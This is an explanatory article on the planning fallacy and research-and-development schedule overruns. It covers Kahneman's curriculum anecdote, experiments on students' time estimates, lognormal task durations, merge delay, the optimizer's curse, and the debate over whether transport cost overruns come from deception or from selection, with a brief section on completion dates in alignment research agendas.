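# Planning Fallacy and Schedule Overruns in Research and Development Projects

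## What a schedule overrun is and how it is measured

A schedule overrun is the time a project takes beyond its estimated duration. Research and development projects overrun so often that psychologists, software engineers and government departments have each produced a literature on the problem. The best-known explanation is the planning fallacy, in which people predict that their own task will finish sooner than it does, even when they know that similar past tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s.

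### The curriculum project

In the 1970s, Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. He recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he assembled a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert in curriculum development. The team met on Friday afternoons. After about a year, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had run a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long the team would need to submit a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

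Kahneman then asked Fox how long other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team below average, but not by much. The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later, but by then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

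The two-year answers came from what Kahneman and Tversky call the inside view, a forecast built from the project's own steps and details. The team knew how many chapters it had to write and how long the first two had taken, and the cautious members probably added a few months. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, a forecast built from how similar finished projects turned out. The reference class is the set of projects the forecaster treats as similar.

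Kahneman and Tversky had already drawn the distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, where they called the two approaches "internal" and "external". They cited scientists and writers as people who underestimate their projects despite long experience of missing their own schedules, and noted that the error often persists even when underestimating carries a penalty. They thought a safety margin rarely corrects it because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo traced the habit to a tendency to treat each problem as unique.

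*Backward planning*, a study of how the direction of planning affects time predictions, defines the planning fallacy as underestimating how long a task will take despite realizing that similar tasks have taken longer. A low estimate made without that knowledge is therefore not an instance of the fallacy. Of the people in the story, Fox fits this definition most closely. He knew the history of the other teams but still wrote down about two years. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, remarked that what Fox knew had made no contact with what he said. His colleagues did not know that history until Fox told them. The difference matters for correcting estimates, because better data will help a team that lacks it, but Fox's case shows that a person can have the data and still not use it. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in experiments on people predicting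 how long their own tasks will take.

The story is weak evidence because it covers only one project and the reference class came from one man's memory. Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke, and in 2007 he admitted that he no longer knew whether he remembered the event or only the story.

### The overrun ratio

The overrun ratio is the actual duration divided by the estimated duration. If a team estimates 12 months and takes 18, the ratio is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5, meaning the project took 50% longer than estimated. A ratio of 1.0 means the project finished on time, and a ratio below 1.0 means it finished early.

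Dividing an overrun by the original estimate makes very different projects comparable. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that development projects in different technologies have costs too different to compare directly, but that the percentage by which they exceed their budgets depends largely on how realistic the planning was, a factor common to all projects. The same reasoning applies to time, so the delays of a textbook and a radar system can be compared as percentages of their estimated durations.

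Even so, the ratio for the curriculum project is uncertain. In the 1993 account, which *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces, the project was finished "some eight years later", apparently counted from the meeting. In 2007 Kahneman said that the book took eight years to write, which could include the year of work before the meeting. The ratio also depends on whether that first year is counted at all.

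| | Counting from the meeting | Counting from the project's start |
|---|---|---|
| Finished eight years after the meeting | 8 ÷ 2 = 4.0 | 9 ÷ 3 = 3.0 |
| Finished eight years after the start | 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 | 8 ÷ 3 = 2.7 |

All of these figures describe the same late book. The right-hand figures are lower because they count the year already worked in both the estimate and the outcome, and that year adds nothing to the overrun. The endpoint is also a little uncertain, because the team estimated the time to a submitted draft, while the eight years run to a completed book.

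Some researchers divide the error by the actual figure instead of the estimate, a standard measure in software estimation that can give odd results. Jørgensen, in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software Development Effort Estimation*, gives the example of a job estimated at 1,000 work-hours. If the job needs 3,000 hours, the error is 2,000 ÷ 3,000, or 0.67. If it needs only 590, the error is 410 ÷ 590, or 0.69. The measure therefore rates the estimate as more accurate in the first case, even though the job took three times as long as estimated. The overrun ratios, 3.0 and 0.59, are much closer to how a client would see the two outcomes.

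### Effort, elapsed time and percentiles

Hours of work measure effort, which is different from the elapsed time on the calendar. Larger projects usually count effort in person-months, where one person-month is one person's full-time work for a month. Four people can do twenty-four person-months of work in six months if the work divides evenly among them. If two of them leave for another project on the first day, the same work takes twelve months. The ratio of actual to estimated effort is then 1.0, but the ratio of actual to estimated elapsed time is 2.0.

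Kahneman says that divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies brought long periods in which his curriculum team made little or no progress. Such periods make a project longer without adding to the effort spent on it. Much of the software literature reports effort overruns, which can therefore understate how late the projects were.

Before work starts, a project has a range of possible durations, some more likely than others, and a single-number estimate has to represent that range. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) illustrates the options with a drive to work. Across 1,000 mornings, the most common driving time is 30 minutes. The median is about 37 minutes, meaning half of the drives take that long or less. The mean, or average, is about 40 minutes because a few very long drives pull it upward. Ninety percent of the drives take 55 minutes or less.

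Planners label these figures P50, P80 and so on. A project has a 50 percent chance of finishing within its P50 duration, which is the median, and an 80 percent chance of finishing within its P80. For the drive to work, the P90 is 55 minutes. Some organisations plan around the P50 and set the budget at the P85.

A commuter who always estimates thirty minutes, the most likely time for her trip, will take longer than that on about seven mornings in ten. Over ten mornings she will estimate 300 minutes in total and spend about 400, a ratio of 1.33. She overruns even though she has judged the roads correctly, because her estimate is the most likely time rather than the average, which is about 40 minutes.

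Abandoned projects have no final duration to put into the ratio. Using Fox's figures, suppose that 40 percent of teams never finish and the rest finish at times spread evenly between seven and ten years. Half of all teams would then be done after about nine and a half years, which is the P50 for a team at that stage. There would be no P80, because only 60 percent of teams ever finish. An average over the finished books alone would be eight and a half years and would leave out the teams that never finish.

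### What a stated date means

Suppose a research group proposes to deliver results in three years. That date may be a target the leader chose to keep people moving, or a promise made to fit the funder's three-year grants. It may be a conditional plan that assumes the group hires five people and the first experiment works. Or it may be a median forecast, meaning the group thinks it has an even chance of finishing by then.

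Only the forecast can be biased, because it alone is a claim about what will happen. A single miss does not show bias, since even a forecaster with perfect judgment misses half of her P50 dates and a fifth of her P80 dates. Bias is evident only when a forecaster's miss rates are well above these over many projects. A conditional plan can also count as a forecast, but only when its conditions were met.

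People seldom say what kind of estimate they are giving. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold reviewed textbooks and research papers and found that writers frequently use "effort estimate" without saying whether it means the most likely effort, the planned effort or the budget. For *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 423 developers in Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate four programming tasks, then asked what they had meant by their estimates. Thirty-seven percent meant the effort they would need if they met no problems, or no major ones. Another 27 percent meant the most likely effort, 9 percent meant a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5 percent meant the median. The other 22 percent could not say or meant something else. Developers within the same company disagreed about as much as the whole group did.

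In a companion study in the same paper, Jørgensen had 42 software companies estimate the effort for two systems and then state how probable it was that the actual effort would be higher. For the more complex system, 36 percent of the companies put that probability above 80 percent. If such a project runs over, the client will see a failed forecast, although the company expected the overrun when it gave the estimate.

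The surveys covered only small tasks measured in hours of work, and Jørgensen acknowledges that some developers may have settled on a meaning only when he asked for one. But the surveys do show that, without more information, readers cannot tell from a table of late projects how optimistic the planners were. Readers can still use the table to adjust the next target date. If a laboratory's projects have run at a ratio of 2.0 for a decade, it is sensible to double the time planned for the next one, whatever the people there privately believe.

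### The baseline

Measuring an overrun requires a baseline, which is a schedule estimate made on a known date. Long projects usually have several. For example, proposers might expect a project to last 4 years. The team raises the estimate to 6 years after the design work, and the project takes 8, with all three durations counted from the same start. The ratio of actual to estimated duration is 8 ÷ 4 = 2.0 using the proposal and 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 using the post-design estimate.

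Both ratios are correct, but they are not interchangeable. Someone who applies the 1.33 to a new 4-year proposal will expect the project to last about 5 years and 4 months, and will be wrong by more than two and a half years. The ratio has to come from estimates made at the same stage as the one it is meant to correct. An organisation can also make its overruns look smaller by revising its estimates often and measuring only against the latest, since a date set a week before delivery is nearly always right.

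Project teams can also change what they deliver. Jørgensen describes a software provider that has priced a job at 1,000 hours and soon finds that this is far too low. To avoid a loss, the provider may skimp on qualities the client is unlikely to check, such as how easy the program is to maintain, and finish close to the estimate. This improves the measured accuracy but makes the product worse. Conversely, one company that rewarded accurate estimates found that its project leaders estimated high and spent the spare time polishing the product. Jørgensen doubts that adding 30 percent to every estimate will remove the bias, because a project leader who knows about the addition can take 30 percent off beforehand or build something bigger. Researchers have at least as much freedom to change what they deliver, because they can often narrow a question and then declare it answered.

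### Timelines for alignment research

An alignment research agenda is a research program that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. It states a problem and an approach to solving it, and may include a completion date. A reader who wants to know when the work will be done has to judge how reliable that date is.

Kahneman and Tversky counted the date of an effective cure for leukemia among the forecasts for which past cases offer little or no guidance. A research agenda that has to solve an unsolved scientific problem looks much more like that case than like writing a textbook. But they also suggested comparing unlike development projects by how far each exceeded its own plan. How much the records of software, defense and space projects can contribute depends on whether that suggestion also applies to open-ended research.

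We could estimate how much to correct the stated timelines of alignment agendas by looking at how far similar dates have slipped in the past, including dates that were targets or promises. Measuring whether alignment researchers are optimistic about their own agendas is harder, because it requires sincere written forecasts by researchers about their own work, as well as the actual outcomes.

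## How a person's own time estimate comes out too low

Students are convenient subjects for studying optimism about one's own work because they often plan essays and theses and finish most of them within weeks. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked undergraduates when they would finish such tasks and then checked when they did.

### Late theses

In their first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked each to predict the submission date as accurately as possible. Each student also gave a best-case date, which assumed that the work would go perfectly, and a worst-case date, which assumed that it would go as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

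On average, the students predicted they would finish their theses in 33.9 days and took 55.5, an overrun ratio of 1.64. Their best-case predictions averaged 27.4 days and their worst-case predictions 48.6, so the average thesis took about a week longer than the average worst case. These averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Many finished within five or ten days of their predicted date, but some very late theses raised the average completion time.

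Only 30 percent of the students finished by their best-guess date. That alone does not prove bias, because a commuter who always quotes her most likely driving time is late about as often. The worst-case dates are stronger evidence, since fewer than half the students met even those. In *It's About Time* (1995), the same three psychologists asked students for dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent likely to finish an academic project. The students met those dates 13, 19 and 45 percent of the time, respectively.

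The other tasks in the 1994 paper were shorter, but students were late with them too.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun ratio | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 29.7% |
| School project planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37.1% |
| Personal task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 42.5% |
| School project, deadline written down first | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 43.6% |
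| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29.3% |

Each ratio divides one average by another. Except for the tutorial, the averages cover only work that students had finished when the researchers last checked. For the school projects they planned for the coming week, students were on average 74 percent certain of meeting their dates, and they met 37 percent of those dates.

### From a plan to a date

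Buehler and colleagues trace the error to the inside view, in which people picture themselves finishing on a certain date and use that date as their estimate. They left 78 students alone with a tape recorder and asked them to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. One student talked through a free morning, afternoon classes and some fieldwork, and concluded that the project would be done at about seven. On average, 71 percent of a student's remarks were plans like this, while 3 percent were about possible problems with the project, 6 percent about past successes and 1 percent about past problems.

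A plan of this kind includes the work but leaves out most of what interrupts it. For example, the computer tutorial took about an hour, and students had one or two weeks to do it. On average, they finished more than a day later than they predicted. They can hardly have misjudged the length of the tutorial by that much, so they probably misjudged when they would get round to it among everything else they had to do.

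People who do think of earlier delays can still explain them away. The researchers asked the students in the think-aloud study to explain one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. Raters scored how temporary each cause was and how specific it was to the one project, both on seven-point scales. Students' explanations of their own lateness scored higher than their explanations of their friends' on both temporariness (4.7 against 3.8) and specificity (4.2 against 3.6). A student who blames last month's late essay on a broken printer has no reason to add time to this month's. But the students chose which occasions to describe, and they may have picked delays that really were exceptional.

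Finally, people adjust the imagined date to allow for trouble, but they tend to adjust it too little. The thesis students' best guesses were only 6.5 days later than their best-case dates, whereas they finished 28 days after those dates. In another experiment, a quarter of the participants did not change their time estimate when told to assume that nothing unexpected would happen, presumably because they had already been assuming that.

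Insufficient adjustment is also one explanation of anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgment close to a number one has just seen. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which software professionals learned that a customer expected a job to take 800, 40 or 4 hours, but were told to disregard the figure. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours, compared with 160 hours among professionals who saw no figure. A person's own optimistic plan may act as an anchor in the same way, though this experiment did not test that.

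The evidence that students underestimate is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. In the think-aloud study, students who finished on time devoted 12 percent of their remarks to past experience, compared with 5 percent for those who finished late, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In the tutorial study, students with the longer deadline predicted much later dates, yet only 4 percent of all students mentioned the deadline when listing their thoughts. People's reports of their thoughts evidently leave out some of what influences their predictions.

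### Rival explanations

Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in a 2005 review, *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, that people underestimate how long tasks will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. On this account, even someone who carefully consults her memory will predict too little time, whereas the account above assumes that people know how long past tasks took but neglect that knowledge. Roy and his colleagues did not claim that this rules out other causes.

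The two accounts imply different corrections. A reminder might be enough if people neglect accurate memories, but they need written records if the memories are wrong.

Some evidence favours neglect. A survey of Canadian taxpayers, published in 1997, found that they posted their returns about a week later than they had predicted, although they accurately remembered when they had posted them in earlier years. The students who did the computer tutorial recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline. They finished this one several days before it, which was earlier than their memories suggested but still later than they had predicted. However, both cases concern when people finish, whereas Roy and his colleagues were writing about how long a task takes. People may well remember the date they finished an essay better than the hours it took.

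An unpublished experiment with Sudoku puzzles comes closer to testing their claim. Over seven days, students predicted how long a puzzle would take, attempted it and then learned their actual time. The puzzles were about equally hard. One typical student kept predicting that he would beat his best time on the next puzzle, even after failing to finish one within the 60 minutes allowed. Many of the others showed the same tendency. The students are unlikely to have misremembered a time they had learned only a day earlier, so faulty memory cannot be the whole cause of their low estimates.

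A third explanation is that wanting to finish early lowers people's estimates without speeding up their work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an origami experiment, probably one that the psychologist Stephen Byram published in 1997, in which some participants could earn money by being among the fastest to fold a figure. They predicted shorter times than participants who were offered nothing, but took about as long. When motivated to finish fast, people with a strong desire for control even predicted a shorter wait while watching a bowl fill with tap water.

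In another study, paying people for accuracy did not help either. Participants earned $2 for predicting their time to within a minute and $4 for predicting it to within 30 seconds, but their predictions were too high and less accurate than those of unpaid participants.

People might also give early dates to make a good impression. To check for this, Buehler and colleagues told half the students in their study of everyday tasks that its purpose was to test the accuracy of predictions. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. *The Social Implications of Planning* (Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, 2006) found no optimistic bias when people made their predictions anonymously. The results are compatible because all the students in the earlier study knew that the researchers would see their answers. A research leader's published timeline is not anonymous, so the wish to impress may matter more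 for research agendas than it did for student essays.

These explanations are compatible. The evidence for motivation is good in one respect, because predicted times fell when experimenters changed the incentive. But students also underestimated in studies that offered no reward for speed, so the bias doesn't require such incentives. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) distinguish mistaken beliefs from the problem of leaving too much of the work to the end. People who know they do this can still predict the completion date correctly.

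### Predicting for other people

If concentrating on one's own plan causes the optimism, people without such a plan should be less optimistic. Buehler and colleagues tested this by recruiting 123 observers, three for each of 41 tutorial students, to predict when the student would finish. One observer read the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, another read the student's account of when he or she usually finished assignments, and a third read both. All three also saw the student's own prediction.

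On average, the students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Nearly half the observers referred to the student's past when listing their thoughts, compared with 2 percent of the students, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. The past record explains only part of the gap, since observers who had read only the student's own thoughts still predicted 8.0 days.

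On average, the observers' predictions were 1.7 days too pessimistic and the students' were 1.3 days too optimistic. Ignoring direction, the average error was 2.7 days for observers and 1.8 for students, a difference that could be due to chance. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and accepting the "hideously long" answer as true. The outsiders in this experiment gave answers that were too long, but they were other undergraduates with no special experience of the task.

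Later studies have not always found a difference between predictions for oneself and predictions for others. Predictions of one's own time for assembling a computer stand were as accurate as predictions for the average person. In a study of people learning to use voicemail, highly experienced observers were more optimistic than the novices who had to do it, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn, which would offset much of the benefit of having no stake in the task.

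### Short tasks and long tasks

Researchers have found underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work, as *Backward planning* notes, but it is not universal. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed studies in which people predicted how long tasks would take to perform. In a later book, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen summarise the review, reporting a typical average error of 20 to 30 percent and no general tendency to predict too little or too much. Predictions for laboratory tasks showed no bias on average. In software, people often judged small tasks correctly or overestimated them, while projects of at least 100 work-hours had a median overrun of about 20 percent. *Casting a long shadow* (2025), a retrospective essay on Kahneman's work on the planning fallacy, argues that his ideas upended the study of project management but does not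 offer a new test of them.

The review and the student experiments mostly measure different things, although their findings seem to contradict each other. Buehler's students predicted the day they would finish, while the review deals mainly with working time.

Laboratory tasks are also short and predictable, so people have little to overlook. More can go wrong in longer tasks, which would explain why people tend to underestimate how long they will take. This pattern appears in both experiments and project records, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that the records can exaggerate it or show it when it doesn't exist.

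Suppose several equally skilled workers do the same job and each estimates 100 hours. By luck, some take 80 hours and others 120. An analyst who judges a job's size by its actual time will class the 120-hour jobs as large and the 80-hour jobs as small. She will conclude that people underestimate large jobs and overestimate small ones, although all the jobs were the same size.

Sorting by estimate creates the opposite illusion. If every job takes 100 hours and the estimates vary from 80 to 120, the jobs that look large are the ones people overestimated. This may be why software records do not all agree. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a Shape of Code blog post on research into software estimates, reports that developers tend to underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. Applying a task-length correction therefore requires knowing whether the analyst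 defined length by estimated or actual time.

People are also more optimistic when asked how much they can do in a fixed time than when asked how long a fixed amount of work will take. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, participants with two hours to spare and twelve possible errands chose errands that would have taken about five hours. In another, students thought they could read four pages in five minutes but only ten pages in thirty. A funder that asks applicants what they will achieve with a three-year grant therefore invites more optimism than one that asks how long a given project will take.

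### Simple remedies

An obvious remedy is to have people recall how long similar work took. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 123 students who were given the computer tutorial. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described when they had finished similar assignments and were told to keep that experience in mind. A third group also recalled their experience, then worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and described a plausible way that could happen.

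| | Prediction only | Recall | Recall linked to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by predicted date | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Recall alone did not make predictions significantly later. Linking the past to the task made them about a day and a half later and removed the bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate than before, because more students now predicted too late a date. It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked, since writing a gloomier story might have been enough without any reference to the past.

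Removing the bias is still worthwhile for someone planning many projects, because early and late finishes will then roughly cancel out. It is less helpful to someone with only one project, who needs to know whether that project's date is wrong.

Another remedy is to list the parts of a task before estimating the whole, which psychologists call unpacking. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans argued for it in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004). For example, people tend to allow more time for Christmas shopping if they first list everyone they must buy presents for. In one experiment, participants predicted that formatting a document would take about eight and a half minutes, or about 13 if they were reminded of components such as italics and special characters. In another study, time predictions averaged 10 percent too low for projects that used checklists and 38 percent too low for those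 that did not, although teams that use checklists may be more careful planners in general.

Unpacking a task into its parts lengthens the estimate, so it helps only when the estimate was too short. In two experiments with small office tasks, participants estimated some tasks one by one and others as a group. Where the group estimates were 13 and 26 percent too low, separate estimates reduced the error to 0 and 8 percent. Where the group estimates were 2 and 5 percent too high, separate estimates increased the error to 9 and 10 percent. Listing easy or obvious parts may not help, and scheduling in detail when and where to do each step can make people more optimistic about the finishing date.

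At least two studies found that asking people what might go wrong did not improve their time predictions, and some found that people asked for many risks became more optimistic than people asked for a few. People who struggle to think of a tenth risk may take the difficulty as a sign that the project is safe. Asking software developers for an ideal-case estimate before a realistic one worked better. It raised their realistic estimates by 30 percent and brought them closer to the outcome. Colby College students writing about the planning fallacy cite another technique, from Buehler and colleagues in 2012, in which people picture the task from a third-person viewpoint and consider more possible setbacks.

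In a 2000 study, Sander Koole and Mascha van't Spijker had people form specific intentions about when, where and how they would do a task. The participants' predictions became even more optimistic, but they started sooner, had fewer interruptions and finished closer to the time they had predicted. They had made their behaviour fit the estimate, which is possible only when a person controls most of what causes delay.

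### From student tasks to years-long projects

The student experiments isolate honest underestimation, which the records of large projects cannot do. A defense contractor's low estimate may be strategic misrepresentation, meaning a deliberate understatement to win approval. Buehler's students had no contract to win, and those who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were as optimistic as the others. People can therefore predict too early a finish date even when they are sincere and confident.

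The size of the error is much harder to apply to R&D projects. Among the student tasks, the overrun ratio ranged from 1.18 to 1.84. Deadlines probably explain some of this variation. In the study of everyday tasks, students whose school projects had deadlines predicted they would finish in 5.9 days. The work was due in 12.9 days on average, and they finished it in 11.0. The deadlines limited how far they could overrun their predictions, and open-ended research often has no such limit.

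The thesis is the closest of these tasks to research, and it had no outside deadline. But the students predicted their dates in the final semester, when they had already done much of the work, so the ratio of 1.64 is weak evidence about forecasts made at the start. They also worked alone, on a kind of project that earlier students had completed many times. A research group has to coordinate people and may not know all the steps.

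Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study of larger work by Kidd, in which professional engineers consistently predicted that they would finish overhauling power station equipment earlier than they did. Those engineers predicted as groups, which may have made their estimates more extreme, and an overhaul is far more routine than research. The student experiments give good reason to expect that a researcher's sincere estimate of a finish date will be too early if it is based only on a plan. Estimating how much time to add requires data from finished projects of similar length and novelty.

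## How overruns arise from skewed durations, selection and incentives

Records of finished projects show how late they were, but not why. If a laboratory's projects take 20 percent longer than planned on average, its staff may be optimistic, but the same overrun could occur even if every estimate were an accurate median.

### Durations stretch further than they shrink

A task planned for one month can finish at most a month early, but it can finish a year late. A common model for task durations is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Its shape depends on the log-standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely durations spread around the median. With a median of 1 month and a σ of 0.6, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.55 and 1.82 months. A task at the slow end of that range takes 0.82 months longer than the median, while one at the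 fast end takes only 0.45 months less.

The mean of a lognormal duration is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Here that is e^0.18, or about 1.20 months.

Suppose a project consists of ten tasks done one after another, each with a median duration of 1 month and a mean of 1.2 months. If the planner correctly estimates each median, the estimates add up to 10 months. But the project takes 12 months on average, because its mean duration is the sum of the task means. Medians of skewed durations don't generally add in this way, so 10 months is not the project's median duration either.

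| | One task | Ten independent tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the median estimates | 1.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Actual median | 1.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Mean | 1.2 months | 12.0 months |
| P80 | 1.7 months | 13.9 months |

The project has only about a one in five chance of finishing within 10 months, even though the planner judged every task correctly. A planner who uses the most likely duration of each task, 0.7 months, underestimates the project by more. The ten tasks then add up to 7 months, which gives an overrun ratio of 1.7. Some of the developers in Jørgensen's survey meant their estimates as most likely durations.

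In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) applied the lognormal model to software. He suspected that developers are good at estimating the median time for a task but bad at estimating the average. In one of his examples, three tasks each have a median of one week, with σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. Adding the medians gives three weeks, but the average total is just over ten weeks, and the most uncertain task accounts for more than seven of them. A planner with little time to refine a schedule should therefore use it on the most uncertain task, which may not be the longest.

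In a dataset of estimated and actual times, Bernhardsson then found a median overrun ratio of 1.0 and a mean of 1.81, as his theory predicts. However, this was his only dataset, he had found it online, and he doubted that it was representative. An average of ratios gives a one-day task as much weight as a three-month one, so 1.81 does not mean that the developers' work as a whole took 81 percent longer than estimated. The ratios included more extreme values than a lognormal curve would predict, and the curve he fitted instead has an infinite mean. He took this loosely to mean that some tasks are essentially impossible.

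### Waiting for the slowest task

Tasks that run side by side cause a different problem, called merge delay. Suppose a team cannot start an experiment until it has its software, data and equipment. Three people work on these independently, and each has a 50 percent chance of finishing within a month. The chance that all three finish within the month is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. With ten such tasks, it is about 0.1 percent.

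If the three tasks follow the earlier lognormal curve, the team waits 1.8 months on average for the last one. Finishing the other two early does not help, because the experiment cannot start until all three are done. Merge delay would occur even without skewed durations, since the latest of several finishing times tends to be later than a typical one.

To have an even chance of starting the experiment on time, the team needs each of the three parallel tasks to have about a 79 percent chance of meeting its date, because 0.79³ is about 0.5. It should therefore plan parallel tasks at roughly their P80. The same rule would be too cautious for tasks in sequence, because early finishes offset late ones. Ten P80 estimates of 1.66 months add up to 16.6 months, but the whole sequence has an 80 percent chance of finishing within 14 months.

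These figures assume that the tasks' delays are independent. If all three parallel tasks depend on the same supplier, they will tend to be late or on time together, and the chance that all are on time will be closer to 50 percent. For tasks in sequence, shared causes of delay leave the average at 12 months but make very long overruns more likely, because early tasks no longer offset late ones as well.

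### Choosing the shortest estimate

Choosing projects by their estimated durations can cause overruns even when the estimators have no bias. Suppose a funder must choose among five projects that would each take 24 months, but has only an estimate for each. Every estimate is as likely to be too long as too short, and the standard deviation of the estimates' natural logarithms is 0.5. A typical set would be 13.4, 18.7, 24.0, 30.7 and 42.9 months. If the funder picks the project with the shortest estimate, it will take 24 ÷ 13.4, or about 1.8, times as long as estimated. The shortest estimate will be too short unless all five are too long, which happens once in 32 times, so about 97 percent of this funder's projects will overrun.

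*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get a worse result than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. When the options are in fact equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). The funder's overrun follows from the figure for five, since 1.16 × 0.5 is 0.58 and e^0.58 is about 1.8.

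Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that applies equally well to durations. The funder chooses the project with the shortest estimate, which may not be the project that would actually be shortest. The chosen project takes at least as long as the actual shortest one, and its estimate is no longer, so its overrun is at least as large. The actual shortest project has an average overrun of zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the chosen project's average overrun is at least zero.

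The average disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) give this figure in a correction to their paper, which originally put it at 0.22. Errors common to all the options also matter less. In Smith and Winkler's example, several strategies for one R&D project rely on the same estimate of technical success. If that estimate is wrong, all the strategies look better or worse together, so choosing among them adds little further bias.

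*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the decision itself need not be bad. The funder in the example loses nothing by picking the project with the 13.4-month estimate, since the others would have taken just as long, but is wrong to put 13.4 months in the schedule. A research team makes the same mistake when it compares several methods, adopts the one that looks quickest and announces a completion date based on that method's estimate.

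### Deception or selection

The main dispute over what selection can explain concerns the costs of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects and found that 86 percent exceeded the estimate. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation by the projects' promoters.

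They reached this conclusion partly by elimination. They argued that honest mistakes should fall about evenly above and below the true cost, but these did not. Mistakes caused by poor methods or inexperience should also have become smaller over time, but costs were as badly underestimated at the end of a 70-year period as at the start. They rejected optimism as the main cause because a whole profession would probably have learned from its errors over seven decades. Promoters, however, had good reason to keep their figures low. American cities, for example, compete for limited federal transit grants, and the penalties for an optimistic forecast are generally slight.

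In the 1980s Wachs, a transport researcher, interviewed American officials, consultants and planners who had worked on transit projects. Several told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the argument from lopsided errors fails. Governments tend to build projects that look cheap for what they offer, and a project is more likely to look cheap if its cost estimate is too low. To see how large this effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail investments proposed for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as true. They added random errors, then selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to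 costs. The selected projects cost about 15 percent more than estimated with errors of 30 percent, and about 30 percent more with errors of 50 percent. The average overruns in 21 published studies ranged from 0 to 50 percent.

Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of those errors, because nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost. They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

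Skewed costs alone would not explain why Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 86 percent of estimates were too low. If costs followed a lognormal curve with the spread in their sample, planners who honestly gave the most likely cost would be too low only about 62 percent of the time. Selection can easily produce 86 percent, as the funder's 97 percent shows. It can also partly explain why overruns did not shrink over time, because forecasters whose estimates are right on average have no bias to unlearn. But better methods should have made their errors smaller, and selection would then have caused smaller overruns. The lack of improvement therefore suggests either that estimates did not become more precise or that something besides selection contributed to the overruns.

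Cost overruns were smaller for roads than for railways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this is because most American highway money follows a formula, while rail projects must compete for approval. The difference fits both explanations, because competition gives promoters a reason to lie and also makes selection stricter, which increases overruns even if everyone is honest.

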